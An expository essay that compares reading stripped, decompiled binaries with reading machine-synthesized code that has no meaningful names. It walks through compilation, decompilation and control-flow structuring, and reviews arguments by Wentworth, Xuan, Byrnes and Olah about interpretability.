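# Binary reverse engineering as a guide to reading machine-generated code that has no meaningful names

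## What compiling removes from a program, and what program search never puts in

Software reverse engineering means working out how a program behaves without its source code. Analysts use it to predict what malware will do, find security holes, and fix old programs whose source code is lost. *DIRE* (Lacomis, Yin and colleagues, 2019) mentions a botnet behind 180,000 infections. Responders reverse engineered its program to work out which domain names the infected machines would contact next, and redirected them.

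Some writers use reverse engineering to estimate how hard it would be to understand programs found by automatic search. The programs that analysts reverse-engineer once had names and comments, while those found by search never did. Whether the estimate applies depends on what each kind of program lacks. A small example, a run-length decoder, shows most of what is missing from each.

### From source code to a stripped binary

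Source code is a program in the form that people write and read. Run-length encoding shortens data by storing each run of equal values as a pair, the run's length and the value, so 7 7 7 0 5 5 becomes (3, 7), (1, 0), (2, 5). A decoder turns the pairs back into the full sequence. The decoder below is an invented example, written in C as if for a program that displays faxes.

```c
/* faxrow.c: unpack scanned fax pages for the viewer */
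#include <stdio.h>
#include <stdlib.h>
#include <string.h>

struct run {
    unsigned char length;
    unsigned char shade;
};

/* Expand one packed row so the viewer can draw it.
   Gives NULL if a damaged file would overrun the row. */
unsigned char *decode_row(const struct run *runs, int n_runs, int width)
{
    unsigned char *row = malloc(width);
    int filled = 0;

    for (int i = 0; i < n_runs; i++) {
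        if (filled + runs[i].length > width) {
            puts("row too long");
            free(row);
            return NULL;
        }
        memset(row + filled, runs[i].shade, runs[i].length);
        filled += runs[i].length;
    }
    return row;
}
```

Four of the functions it calls come from the standard C library: `malloc` reserves memory, `memset` fills a stretch of memory with one value, `free` releases memory, and `puts` prints a line of text.

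A processor cannot run this text, so a chain of tools has to translate it. *LLM4Decompile* (Tan, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual chain for C. A preprocessor deletes the comments and pastes in the library headers named in the `#include` lines. The compiler proper turns the resulting text into assembly code, a notation with roughly one line for each processor instruction. An assembler encodes those lines as zeros and ones. A linker then joins the pieces from all the source files into one executable, called a binary, and connects each function call to its target. People usually call the whole chain "compiling".

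A newly compiled binary may still contain much human-written text. A symbol table lists the names and addresses of functions, and the compiler can add debugging information that links instructions to source lines, variable names and data types. The program runs just as well without either. On Linux, the `strip` tool deletes them, and its manual page, *strip(1)*, summarizes its purpose as "discard symbols and other data from object files". *SK2Decompile* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that software companies routinely strip what they release to make the files smaller and harder for outsiders to read.

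### What a decompiler prints

An analyst who receives the stripped binary starts with a disassembler, which turns the zeros and ones back into assembly code. This direction is easy, since each instruction has a fixed encoding. The test for an overlong row might come out like this (again constructed):

```
movzx  r12d, byte ptr [r14+rbx*2]
lea    eax, [r13+r12]
cmp    eax, ebp
jg     0x4012a0
```

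The four lines load a byte, add it to a running total, compare the total with a limit, and jump elsewhere if the total is greater. Thousands of lines like these are slow to read. A decompiler goes further. It groups instructions into statements, guesses at variables and their types, rebuilds loops (a later section explains how), and prints C-like pseudo-code. Ghidra and Hex-Rays are the common decompilers. For the fax decoder, the pseudo-code might be the following, which is also invented for illustration.

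```c
void *sub_401230(long long a1, int a2, int a3)
{
  char *v3;
  int v4, v5, v6;

  v3 = malloc(a3);
  v4 = 0;
  v5 = 0;
  while ( v5 < a2 ) {
    v6 = *(unsigned char *)(a1 + 2 * v5);
    if ( v4 + v6 > a3 ) {
      puts("row too long");
      free(v3);
      return 0;
    }
    memset(v3 + v4, *(unsigned char *)(a1 + 2 * v5 + 1), v6);
    v4 += v6;
    ++v5;
  }
  return v3;
}
```

All the programmer's identifiers are gone. The name `sub_401230` gives only the function's address in memory, `a1` to `a3` are its arguments, and the `v` names number its local variables. Decompilers do slightly better in a few cases. According to *STRIDE* (2024), Hex-Rays may give the name `result` to a variable that the function returns. *SK2Decompile* (Tan et al.) shows a real example whose unstripped version contains functions called `deadlock_search` and `change_victim`, so a reader can guess at once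 that the code deals with deadlocks in a database. The stripped version has names like `sub_100390` and `sub_100630` instead.

Compiling also removes the comments, which contained the only mention of faxes, and the division into files. Nothing then shows that this function was grouped with other fax code, and in practice it would sit among hundreds of other functions.

Types partly survive compiling. The declaration of `struct run` has disappeared, but the code still steps through memory two bytes at a time and reads the second byte of each pair separately, so a careful reader can tell that `a1` points to a series of two-byte records. *Augmenting Decompiler Output with Learned Variable Names and Types* (2021) notes more generally that memory layout constrains types but not names, which could have been anything without changing the compiled bytes.

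What survives is what the processor or the operating system needs. The operations are all there, and so are the constants and the text "row too long". The names of the library functions survive for a duller reason: the operating system uses them to connect the program to its shared libraries. Jacobowitz, in *strip vs. nm vs. readelf*, a reply on the mailing list of the project that maintains `strip`, explained that the tool leaves this second, "dynamic" symbol table alone because it "is always necessary". (A program that carries its own copy of the library inside it does not need the table, and its library names can go the way of the others.)

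These leftovers are very useful to an analyst. David, Alon and Yahav (2019), in *Neural Reverse Engineering of Stripped Binaries using Augmented Control Flow Graphs*, regard calls to named library functions as the most informative thing in a stripped procedure. In their example, the procedure calls `socket`, `setsockopt` and `connect` in that order, which nearly describes opening a network connection. Bare constants help much less. The number 4, they note, may be a position on the stack, a coded option passed to a function, or an index into a table.

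*ASSEMBLAGE-DEEPHISTORY* (Liu, Fleischmann and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar inventory for language-model agents that search stripped binaries for security flaws. It also rates how well each item is preserved when the same source is compiled with different tools or settings. The rating is high for library names and text strings, moderate for which functions call which, and low for variable names in decompiled code.

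The pseudo-code above has a `while` loop where the programmer wrote `for`, because a decompiler cannot always tell from the binary which one was used. Lacomis and colleagues show a `for` loop and a `while` loop that compile to identical instructions. *SoK* (Kohli, Lee and colleagues, 2026) accordingly calls compilation many-to-one. *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (Shimane, Yoda and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 405 studies, concludes that decompilers do not in general recover the unique original program. They aim for a program that behaves the same and is tolerably readable.

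The same source code can also produce very different pseudo-code. Liu and colleagues compared decompiled versions of the same functions using CodeBLEU, a similarity score that is 1 for identical code. Versions from the same compiler under different settings averaged between 0.53 and 0.69. The average was 0.45 between GCC and Clang builds on Linux, and about 0.3 between Linux and Windows builds. An analyst who has understood a function in one build may not recognise it in another.

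### The same decoder from a program search

Program synthesis is the automatic search for a program that meets a stated requirement, often just a set of examples. *LILO* (Grand, Wong and colleagues, 2023) uses a definition in which the searcher has a library of basic functions and a list of input-output pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, and looks for a program $\pi$ such that $\pi(x_i) = y_i$ for every pair. Many programs will pass, including a useless one that stores the listed answers in a table. The search therefore favours short programs, on the assumption that a short program that fits all the examples probably follows the rule behind them.

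The requirement can also be a logical specification, and run-length coding has been a test case for that kind of search. Koukoutos, Kneuss and Kuncak (2016), in *An Update on Deductive Synthesis and Repair in the Leon Tool*, gave Leon a short decoder and a rule for what counts as a legal encoding. In about 20 seconds, Leon produced a matching encoder and proved it correct. They report that another system, Synquid, can synthesize the decoder as well, though from a narrower choice of building blocks. The variables in Leon's encoder have names like `h0`, `t0` and `rec`, while the names `encode` and `decode` come from the people who wrote the specification.

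Searching from scratch for every task gets expensive fast, because the number of candidate programs explodes with length. One remedy is to let the system extend its own library. DreamCoder, the system that Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, built, alternates between solving tasks and looking back over its solutions for fragments that they share. It turns a shared fragment into a new function if that makes everything shorter overall. *Do Neurons Dream of Primitive Operators?* (2026) writes the quantity to minimise as

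$$L(\text{Library}) + \sum_i L(\text{Program}_i \mid \text{Library})$$

where $L$ stands for length. Suppose a fragment of eight symbols occurs in ten solutions. Spelled out each time, it takes eighty symbols. Defined once and called by a one-symbol name, it takes eight plus ten (ignoring whatever the calls pass to it), so it goes into the library. The resulting functions are invented functions, and later ones can call earlier ones.

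On a set of 218 list-processing tasks, half of them for training, DreamCoder invented about 20 functions. It first found one that filters a list, then used that to build one that returns the largest element, used that to build one that returns the *n*th largest, and used that to sort lists. The sorting program takes five function calls with the extended library and 32 with only the starting functions. Ellis and colleagues estimate that finding the 32-call version by brute force would take more than $10^{72}$ years.

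Here is how such a system might write the run-length decoder. This too is a constructed illustration, and no system produced it.

```
f7   = (λ (a b) (fold cons b a))
f12  = (λ (a b) (map (λ (c) b) (range a)))
f31  = (λ (a b) (fold (λ (c d) (f7 (a c) d)) nil b))

task = (λ (a) (f31 (λ (b) (f12 (car b) (car (cdr b)))) a))
```

`(λ (a b) ...)` means a function with inputs `a` and `b`. The starting library provides `map`, which applies a function to each item of a list; `range`, which makes a list of a given length; `fold`, which combines the items of a list one after another; `cons`, which puts an item at the front; `car`, which takes the first item; `cdr`, which takes the rest; and `nil`, which is the empty list. People chose these names decades ago. A patient reader can see that `f12` repeats a value, `f7` joins two lists, and `f31` applies a function to every item and joins the results.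 Given the list ((3 7) (1 0) (2 5)), the last line returns 7 7 7 0 5 5.

The program found by search has no check for overlong rows. The C programmer included one because he or she worried about damaged files. The search examples contained no damaged files, so a check would only have made the program longer.

These tools number their functions instead of naming them. Stitch, the compression program inside LILO, produces labels such as `fn_42`. Grand and colleagues found that a language model's average success rate on string-editing tasks fell from 76 to 53 per cent when its examples and library contained the numbered functions. They suspected that the rewriting had worked like obfuscation, the deliberate scrambling of code to make it hard to read. Ellis and colleagues had called DreamCoder's libraries interpretable, and the sorting program does make sense once someone explains that one part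 finds the *n*th largest number. Grand and colleagues reply that, without the explanation, reading such a library takes expertise in both the subject and the notation.

### Behaviour, mechanism and purpose

"Understanding" the decoder can mean knowing its behaviour, its mechanism or its purpose. Its behaviour is the relation between its input and output. It takes pairs and outputs each value as many times as its pair specifies. Its mechanism is how the code produces that output. The C version reads memory two bytes at a time and fills a reserved block, while the synthesized version builds a small list for each pair and joins the lists. Its purpose is its role in the larger system. `decode_row` exists so that a viewer can draw a fax.

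Anyone who can run the program can sample its behaviour, and the pseudo-code shows its full mechanism. Its purpose is harder to determine, because the same instructions could also unpack the map of a computer game. From the text "row too long", a reader could guess that the program handles a picture or a grid, but not specifically a fax.

Even when functions are given names, the names can describe how the code works rather than what it is for. When Grand and colleagues had a language model name the functions LILO invented, two that draw polygons got names about moving and rotating in a loop. The names were accurate but wouldn't help someone looking for a function that draws polygons.

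When people talk about the intent behind software, they mean the purpose its designer had in mind. The fax decoder's programmer had one, and a colleague could confirm it. The word fits the synthesized version less well. Whoever chose the examples presumably wanted a decoder, but nobody had a purpose in mind for `f31`. It would have entered the library because it shortened the solutions to a batch of tasks, and whether that counts as a purpose is an open question.

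| | Compiled decoder | Synthesized decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Function names | Lost (`decode_row`) | Never existed; `f31` is a serial number |
| Variable names | Lost (`filled`, `width`) | Never existed |
| Comments | Lost | Never existed |
| Types | `struct run` lost, two-byte spacing remains | General types such as "list of numbers"; no type for a run ever existed |
| Division into files | Lost | Never existed |
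| Text strings and library names | Survive | No strings; names of the starting functions only |
| Intent | Existed, outside the code | For the whole task, perhaps; for `f7`, `f12` and `f31`, none that anyone held |

A reverse engineer working on the left-hand column is trying to recover something a person once knew. Any comparison with the right-hand column needs to account for how much effort it takes to recover that intent and how often the result is right.

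## The argument that unlabeled code has to be read like a compiled binary

The idea that code without meaningful names has to be read like a compiled binary grew out of a complaint about the opposite problem, names that make code sound more capable than it is.

### McDermott's renaming test

AI researchers of the 1970s liked to give the parts of their programs ambitious names. Drew McDermott, himself one of these researchers, made fun of the habit in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976) and called such names "wishful mnemonics". Paine (2009), in a blog post with the same title, explains that a wishful mnemonic describes what the programmer would like the code to do, whatever it really does. Someone who calls the main loop of a program `UNDERSTAND` soon finds it natural to say that the program understands. Envisioning's glossary entry *wishful mnemonics* describes a feedback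 loop in which the name takes the place of evidence.

McDermott proposed renaming the routine `G0034` and seeing whether anyone, including its programmer, still believed it did what its original name described. Names like this come from `gensym`, a function in the programming language Lisp that generates new, meaningless symbols. He applied the same test to the "semantic networks" of the time, which stored knowledge as links between named nodes. Renaming one node changes IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND) to IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073), which he thought "looks much more dubious".

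In *Truly Part of You*, an essay about knowledge that people have only memorised, Eliezer Yudkowsky writes that deleted names "don't grow back". He replaces all the names in a statement with codes, leaving G1071(G1072, G1073), which could be about happiness or hamburgers.

Whether a reader can recover meaningful names depends on what the named parts contain. The HAPPINESS node was empty, so nothing in it could suggest a name. The functions in the synthesized run-length decoder contain enough for a reader to rename `f12` to `repeat` and defend the choice from the code alone. A reader couldn't defend `decode_fax_row` that way, because the code doesn't show what the decoder is for. Replacing meaningful names with arbitrary ones doesn't change a program's behaviour or mechanism, and mainly removes clues to its purpose.

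### Wentworth's argument

Many people believe that neural networks are opaque, while models built from logic, probability or cause and effect are easy to interpret. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth disputed this in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022). His example is a small causal model of the kind that the computer scientist Judea Pearl made popular:

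```
season -> sprinkler -> wet sidewalk -> slippery sidewalk
season -> rain      -> wet sidewalk
```

Each arrow means that one thing influences another. The model looks very easy to interpret, but Wentworth thinks that the English words are responsible for most of this. The mathematics makes no use of them. Suppose that every variable is a yes-or-no matter, with "season" meaning "is it summer?". The model then gives the probability of any combination of answers as

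$$P(s)\,P(k \mid s)\,P(r \mid s)\,P(w \mid k, r)\,P(l \mid w)$$

where $s$ is the season, $k$ the sprinkler, $r$ rain, $w$ wetness and $l$ slipperiness. Eleven numbers complete it: one for the season, two each for the sprinkler, rain and slipperiness, and four for wetness. A computer needs the eleven numbers and the arrows, and nothing else. Wentworth points out that the same structure could describe his sleep. The season affects the room's temperature and how much he exercises, both of these affect how well he sleeps, and his sleep affects the next day's work.

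His argument has roughly four steps:

1. Labels have no effect on what a model computes, so random strings could replace them.
2. Interpreting a model means connecting its internal parts to things in the outside world.
3. The real test is therefore to remove the labels and try to rederive what each part means.
4. For a node in a causal model this is basically the same problem as for a neuron in a neural network, and nobody can solve it better in one case than in the other.

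Wentworth's test is very close to what happens when a software company strips the names from a program and an analyst tries to work out what the pieces are for, though his post doesn't mention binaries.

The first step is hard to dispute for code, since a stripped program runs exactly as before. The second is more of a definition than a finding, and an exchange in the comments on the post shows how much depends on it. A reader imagined a hand-written tree detector that looks for green pixels. The reader called it interpretable but not robust, because anyone who reads the code can predict that it will fail in an autumn forest. Wentworth replied that he would call it uninterpretable, because "tree detector" is a wrong interpretation of something that detects green. The reader wanted to know the mechanism, while Wentworth wanted assurance that the internal part tracks what it supposedly stands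 for. A person can know the mechanism without having that assurance, and for many jobs, such as fixing a crash, knowing the mechanism is enough.

Wentworth also extended the argument to large programs that people write by hand. Variables in such programs gradually stop matching their names, and he thinks many ordinary bugs can be viewed this way. The fax decoder could easily acquire such a bug if a later programmer packed eight black-and-white pixels into each byte and passed the function a number of bytes, but left the argument's name as `width`. Someone who trusted the name would then make a row eight times too long.

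He added that, for systems of equal size, the problem is much worse when a machine generates the system. Another reader asked whether this undermined the title, since people build many logical models by hand but not neural networks. Wentworth answered that a fair comparison needs two systems that can do the same job. Nobody can hand-code a logical model that does what large neural networks do, so a machine would have to generate such a model too, and its nodes would come without trustworthy labels.

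People now often cite Wentworth's post in reply to proposals for more readable AI. In the 2025 discussion *Why are neuro-symbolic systems not considered when it comes to AI Safety?*, a participant suggested that people could understand a system through the library functions it combines to solve a problem, which is close to what DreamCoder does. Someone soon replied with a link to the post.

### Structure and names as separate problems

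Tan Zhi Xuan, whose contributions the Alignment Forum collects as *All of xuan's Comments + Replies*, replied to Wentworth. Xuan was a doctoral student at MIT working on probabilistic programming, which means writing statistical models as programs that make random choices. Xuan is now a professor at the National University of Singapore.

Xuan accepted that program synthesis has a problem with uninformative variable names, but distinguished two kinds of interpretability that Wentworth had treated as one. A program is structurally interpretable if a reader can follow its parts and how they relate, and has naming interpretability if each part has a meaningful label. Xuan thought most synthesis systems already have something like structural interpretability, because their designers choose a space of possible programs that makes sense to humans.

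One of Xuan's examples is a 2019 system by Saad and colleagues that searches for programs describing how a quantity changes over time. It builds each program from a small set of parts, such as a linear trend, a repeating cycle, or a point where the pattern changes. A reader can tell whether the quantity probably has a cycle by checking whether the programs found contain the cyclic part, without having to guess what variable 7 means. The other example is a 2015 system by Lake and colleagues that represents handwritten characters as programs for drawing them.

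This seems right, but the structure here also depends on human choices. People chose "cycle" and "trend" as the building blocks, just as they chose `map` and `fold` for the synthesized decoder, so the reader is relying on labels one level down. That works well for short programs made directly from the starting parts, but less well for a program made from `f31`, which calls functions that other functions supply. The reader then has to expand several numbered definitions before reaching a word that a person chose.

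Researchers had started using language models to undo obfuscation, which includes guessing sensible names for scrambled variables, and Xuan expected the same techniques to work on synthesized code. Natural language could also guide the search, so that the invented functions are closer to concepts that people have words for. The names that a language model later gave to LILO's polygon functions only partly support Xuan's expectation, because they described how the functions worked but missed what they were for.

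Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, answered Xuan. He was happy to believe that a small model of handwriting can have interpretable structure, but he pictured the research leading to a program that models the whole world, from the usual colour of tyres to when a certain inequality is worth trying on a maths problem. Such a program might be a billion times more complicated, and he doubted that its structure would still be readable. He also doubted the naming remedy, because he didn't see how anyone could automatically put English labels on the hunches that the physicist Edward Witten uses when thinking about mathematics.

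Xuan argued that large models can be readable, and gave three examples: the Unity game engine, which models the physical world; Pixar's RenderMan, which models light; and GLEAMviz, which simulates global epidemics. Each may be too complex for any one person to understand, yet Xuan considers them far more interpretable than learned neural models. But people designed all three. They show that a large program can stay readable when its builders take care to keep it so, and Xuan conceded that program synthesis was only beginning to reproduce the human ability to write such programs.

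Byrnes did not dispute that symbolic programs would be easier to read than neural networks, but he thought the comparison was a distraction if neither would be readable by the time AI reaches human-level generality. He returned to the theme in *Inscrutability was always inevitable, right?* (2025), which considers what would happen if programmers wrote all of an AI's knowledge of the world directly into its source code. They would have to include, for example, that there are many kinds of tyre, that some are not black, and that black ones stop looking black when they get muddy. The code would become so long that it would be basically inscrutable. Names may be no problem in that scenario, since people would have written them, and the difficulty would come from the code's length.

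Neither Xuan nor Byrnes had measurements. Xuan was extrapolating from small systems, and Byrnes was reasoning about a system that did not exist. Despite the tone of the exchange, they agreed that the names are missing, that the structure of small synthesized programs is readable, and that nobody has shown how either of these changes with scale.

### The number of unlabeled parts

Another reader agreed with much of Wentworth's post but found its title too strong. Suppose a neural network needs $N$ unlabeled parameters to do a job and a probabilistic program needs $M$. If $M$ is 5 and $N$ is 5,000, the program is obviously easier to interpret, with or without labels. If $M$ is a trillion and $N$ is a quadrillion, the program may still be easier to interpret, but the difference hardly matters because nobody could understand either. The reader suggested a milder title, saying roughly that logical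 and probabilistic systems can be giant inscrutable messes too.

Someone else doubted that $M$ would be much smaller than $N$ in the cases that matter. A probabilistic program can work with few parameters when its builders understand the process well, as in a physics experiment, or when the data are too noisy to support a more detailed model. Otherwise, this reader expected a flexible probabilistic model to need about as many parameters as a neural network.

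The objection is a good one, and it makes Wentworth's claim more useful because size can be measured. But the size of a synthesized program is easy to measure badly. DreamCoder's sorting program is short only because the library contains the functions it calls. Understanding how it sorts requires reading those functions too, so an accurate count of the unlabeled parts includes every library function the program calls, directly or indirectly. The number of definitions can grow even as each program gets shorter.

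### Olah's analogy with binaries

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how neural networks compute their outputs. Chris Olah, one of its founders, compares this work to reverse engineering a compiled program in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022). He is writing only about neural networks. The first two columns below follow his table, and the third extends the comparison to programs found by search.

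| Ordinary program | Neural network | Synthesized program |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Mechanistic interpretability | Reading the program and its invented library |
| Binary | Parameters, the numbers that training sets | Program text |
| Processor, virtual machine or interpreter | Network architecture | Interpreter for the starting language |
| Memory | Activations, the numbers passing through the network as it runs | Values passed between functions |
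| Variable or memory location | Neuron, or a direction in the space of activations | Numbered function, or an argument such as `a` |

Olah points out that no one can understand a complicated function by trying all its inputs, because there are too many. Even ten pairs of bytes, a very short input for the fax decoder, can take $2^{160}$ values, or about $10^{48}$. Reverse engineers can still understand what a program does on every input, because its code is a short description of what happens in each case. A network's parameters are also a finite description, so there is hope of understanding them in the same way. Olah admits that the largest language models have hundreds of billions of parameters, but says that compiled operating systems are very large too, and "we're often able to eventually understand them".

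Olah next considers variables. A line like `y = x + 5` means little to someone who doesn't know what `x` and `y` are, and their meaning depends in turn on how other operations use them. A reverse engineer has no names to go on, only a stretch of the running program's memory, and must divide it into variables before working out what each one represents. Olah describes the two jobs together as assigning meaning to positions in memory. He says the equivalent for neural networks, finding and understanding interpretable neurons, is arguably the central task of the field. He considers this more important than modularity, the division of a program into separate parts, though many people expect the reverse. Olah thinks modularity makes a program easier to understand, but that understanding it at all requires meaningful variables. He would rather face a program written as one giant function than one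 whose memory doesn't divide into coherent variables.

Neural networks are especially hard to divide into variables. Ordinary programs mostly use a byte of memory for one thing at a time, partly because programmers find this easier to think about and partly because hardware handles it efficiently. Some neurons likewise respond to one thing, but many respond to several unrelated things, and Olah calls these polysemantic. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) still treats breaking a network into suitable parts as the first step in reverse engineering it.

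Olah's points about input size and about operations and variables getting their meaning from each other apply fully to symbolic code. The problem of dividing memory applies partly to stripped binaries, where a decompiler has to guess at variables, and hardly at all to synthesized programs, whose functions and arguments are already separate. In this respect, `f12` is easier to interpret than a neuron, but it may still appear in unrelated tasks, and then the question of what it is for may have several answers or none.

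I would not lean hard on the operating system example, however,

 since people wrote those systems. Olah gives two reasons why their memory is laid out conveniently, and one of them is that programmers prefer it so. Analysts could also draw on published manuals and on years of experience with how such systems usually work. Their success shows that size alone doesn't defeat reverse engineering. It is weaker evidence about a program of the same size that no person ever had to keep in mind.

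Some researchers now take the analogy literally and turn neural networks into code. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) describes a method for extracting programs from small trained transformers, the type of network behind language models. People can convert programs written in the language RASP into transformers, and the new method does the reverse. The researchers found simple algorithms in some of these networks and extracted them automatically as readable code.

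*A new approach to interpretability* (2026) presents Sutra, an earlier-stage attempt at a language whose programs compile into the kind of computation that a small neural network performs. After training has adjusted the numbers, its developer writes them back into Sutra source code, which compiles into a computation that matches the trained network to floating-point precision. The developer calls Wentworth's post the standard objection to such work, and replies that anyone can check this match without trusting any variable names. That is correct, but it answers a different question from Wentworth's, because the match concerns only behaviour. The developer acknowledges that the code would express what process the network carries out, not what its representations mean. So far the method works only for specific trained parameters, not for programs in general.

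### A programmer that keeps no notes

Christine Lemmer-Webber, a software developer, considered a machine reading its own code, whereas everyone so far has imagined a human reader. In *Comments and byte-compiled Lojban*, Lemmer-Webber (2015) thought that computers that could really design and write new programs would need variable names and comments, or something like them, although people often say these exist only for humans. Without them, the machine would be reverse engineering "purpose" all the time, "which can be both expensive and faulty". She thought it would do better to record the reason for each change next to the code, perhaps in a compact form of Lojban, an artificial language with a grammar based on logic.

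This short blog post has no experiment behind it, but it makes a point that the other arguments leave out, which is that missing names make readers repeat work. A reader who works out what `f31` does and writes nothing down will have to work it out again next time, and may get a different answer.

Her remedy requires a programmer that has reasons to record. She had in mind a machine that plans, and she explicitly excluded genetic algorithms, which improve programs by random variation and selection. DreamCoder is closer to those algorithms. It could attach a note to `f31` that lists the tasks that use the function and the number of symbols it saves. Such a note might help a reader, but DreamCoder would have no design decision to record.

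### What would count for or against the argument

Ordinary code offers a fairly direct test of Wentworth's claim about labels. If names supply much of what readers understand, people should do noticeably worse on a program after someone replaces its names with `v1` and `v2`, even though its structure hasn't changed. Experiments have tried this. A small loss would favour Xuan's view that readers can understand much of a program from its structure. The result would depend on the question readers had to answer, though, since someone can trace a program's output without knowing what the program is for.

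Xuan's hope for language models suggests a test that compares two kinds of unlabeled code. A model that has learned names from human programs should be able to name the functions in a stripped binary, and its answers can be checked against the original names. If it names invented functions of similar size about as well, the lack of a human author matters little. If it does much worse, it was probably recognising human programmers' habits, library names or text strings in the binary rather than working out each function's purpose from the instructions. Names for invented functions are difficult to score because there are no original names to compare them with. One would have to test whether a new name helps somebody find, use or change the function correctly.

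The way analysts work also bears on Olah's operating systems. Their record is a reasonable guide to synthesized programs if they mostly reason from the instructions themselves. But if they mostly look for strings, familiar library calls and common programming patterns, their record is too optimistic a guide, and a synthesized program could take much more work to read than a binary with the same number of functions.

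Byrnes's prediction is the hardest to test, because nobody can yet time a person reading a symbolic model of the whole world. But researchers can measure how the time needed to understand a program grows with its size. If a program with twice as many functions takes about twice as long to understand, a large team or many machine readers could handle much larger programs. If the time grows much faster, because each function's meaning depends on many others that also lack names, adding readers will help far less.

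## Recovering structure: from machine instructions to readable statements

A decompiler automatically turns the bytes of a stripped binary into pseudo-code in a fairly fixed order of steps. Shimane and colleagues sorted 394 studies by stage and found that hand-written rules and program analysis still dominate these early steps, while learned models are used mostly for naming and for polishing the finished output. The rules draw heavily on knowledge of how compilers work, so knowing a binary's origin helps the reader even at this stage, before anyone asks what a function is for.

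### Telling instructions from data

An executable file contains both instructions and data, and nothing in a byte marks it as one or the other. On the x86 processors found in most PCs, instructions also vary in length, so the meaning of a byte depends on where reading starts. The five bytes `B8 01 00 00 00` put the number 1 into a register. A disassembler that starts one byte late instead reads two valid instructions that add numbers to memory.

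The usual remedy is to start where the program starts and follow every jump and call, since anything reached that way must be code. This misses functions that the program calls only through an address it looks up or computes while running. To find those, the disassembler has to rely on signs such as the instructions compilers usually put at the start of a function. No method can get every case right, because deciding whether a program ever executes a given byte is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops. Ordinary compilers make guessing much easier by mostly keeping code and data in separate regions, but malware authors can mix the two on purpose.

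### Lifting and the control-flow graph

The decompiler next translates, or "lifts", the instructions into an intermediate language, a small notation that is the same for every processor. In the fax decoder, the test for an overlong row used one instruction to compare two numbers, which set some status bits in the processor, and another to read those bits and jump. Lifting makes the connection explicit:

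```
t1 = byte at (r14 + 2*rbx)
t2 = r13 + t1
if t2 > ebp, go to 0x4012a0
```

A mistake in lifting an instruction carries over into everything that follows. Decompilers have ordinary software bugs, at this stage and others. *Bin2Wrong* (2025) describes a tool that looks for these bugs by varying the source code, compiler, optimization settings and file format together. The tool found 48 new bugs while testing seven decompilers, and developers confirmed 30.

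The decompiler then arranges the lifted code into a control-flow graph. Its nodes are basic blocks, stretches of code that always run from top to bottom, and its arrows show where control can pass from one block to another. Some arrows are hard to get right. The C library function `error` prints a message, then returns if its first argument is zero and ends the program otherwise. Basque, Bajaj and colleagues (2024), in *Ahoy SAILR! There is No Need to DREAM of C*, point out that the compiler GCC takes this into account and generates no path onwards from a call that never returns. A decompiler that doesn't do the same draws an arrow from the call to whatever code comes next in the file.

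### Turning jumps into a loop

At this point the program still consists of blocks and jumps. Recovering loops and conditions from them is called control-flow structuring. Here is an invented function that adds up the run lengths in a fax row:

```
A:  total = 0;  i = 0
B:  if i >= n, go to D
C:  total = total + length[i];  i = i + 1;  go to B
D:  return total
```

A decompiler can structure it as follows:

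1. The arrows are A→B, B→C, B→D and C→B.
2. C→B leads back to a block that every path to C has already passed through. An arrow like this is called a back-edge and indicates a loop.
3. The loop consists of B and C. Control enters it only at B and leaves it only for D, so a single C statement can represent both blocks.
4. B tests the condition before C runs, so the statement is a `while` loop. Control leaves when `i >= n`, so the loop continues while `i < n`.
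5. The decompiler replaces B and C with one node. That leaves A, the loop and D in a straight line.

```c
total = 0;  i = 0;
while (i < n) {
    total = total + length[i];
    i = i + 1;
}
return total;
```

Ghidra and Hex-Rays match parts of the graph against known patterns. When nothing matches, they remove an arrow, print it as a `goto` statement (a bare jump to a labelled line), and try again. *Dream Decompiler* (Yakdan, 2015) reported that for one sample of the Zeus malware, Hex-Rays printed 1,571 gotos in 49,514 lines, or about one every 32 lines.

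Adding more patterns helps, but Behner, Enders and Padilla (2025), in *No Goto, No Cry?*, argue that no collection can be complete, because compilers and obfuscators can vary the control-flow graph endlessly. In one of their examples, the source was an ordinary `switch` statement, which chooses among several cases. A research decompiler recovered it, but Hex-Rays and Ghidra printed gotos instead.

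Other graphs match no C statement until the decompiler changes something. It can print a goto, copy a block, repeat a condition, or add a variable that records where control should go next. Behner and colleagues think it's practically impossible to determine which choice gives the most readable function overall. A goto out of two nested loops may be easier to follow than an extra variable that both loops have to check.

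*No More Gotos* (2015) introduced DREAM, the first decompiler whose output contained no goto statements. DREAM avoids them mostly by repeating conditions. Another decompiler, rev.ng, avoids them by copying code.

### Undoing what the compiler did

Basque and colleagues thought that a decompiler should remove only the gotos that the compiler caused, rather than all of them. It should keep those that programmers wrote on purpose. Version 6.1 of the Linux kernel contains 3,754 gotos.

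To find the causes, they compiled Coreutils, a set of standard command-line tools, with GCC's usual optimizations and traced all 3,002 gotos that Hex-Rays printed. Turning off one optimization, jump threading, reduced the number to 2,121, and turning off six more reduced it to 602. About 17 per cent of the unwanted gotos came from transformations that GCC applies even when the user asks for no optimization.

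Jump threading copies code. In a simplified version of their example, a programmer writes:

```c
if (a && b) first();
second();
if (b) third();
```

If the first test succeeds, `b` must be true, and testing it again wastes time. GCC therefore makes an extra copy of `second()` for that case and jumps from there straight to `third()`. The decompiler prints what it finds:

```c
if (a && b) { first(); second(); goto L; }
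second();
if (b) { L: third(); }
```

The behaviour is the same, but a reader has to work out why `second()` appears twice. Cross jumping does the reverse. If two branches end in `return -1`, GCC keeps one copy and makes the other branch jump to it.

SAILR, the structuring method that Basque and colleagues built, checks the code around each goto for signs of such transformations and reverses them. It merges blocks that the compiler seems to have copied, and copies blocks that the compiler seems to have merged. The researchers tested it on 7,355 functions from 26 widely used Linux packages. To keep the comparison fair, they reimplemented DREAM's and rev.ng's methods in their own decompiler.

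| | Gotos | Function calls | Boolean operators | Average distance from source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | 1,367 | 53,995 | 6,180 | 0 |
| SAILR | 2,673 | 52,558 | 3,980 | 22.6 |
| Hex-Rays | 6,115 | 52,508 | 4,279 | 22.5 |
| Ghidra | 6,575 | 53,202 | 4,850 | 25.5 |
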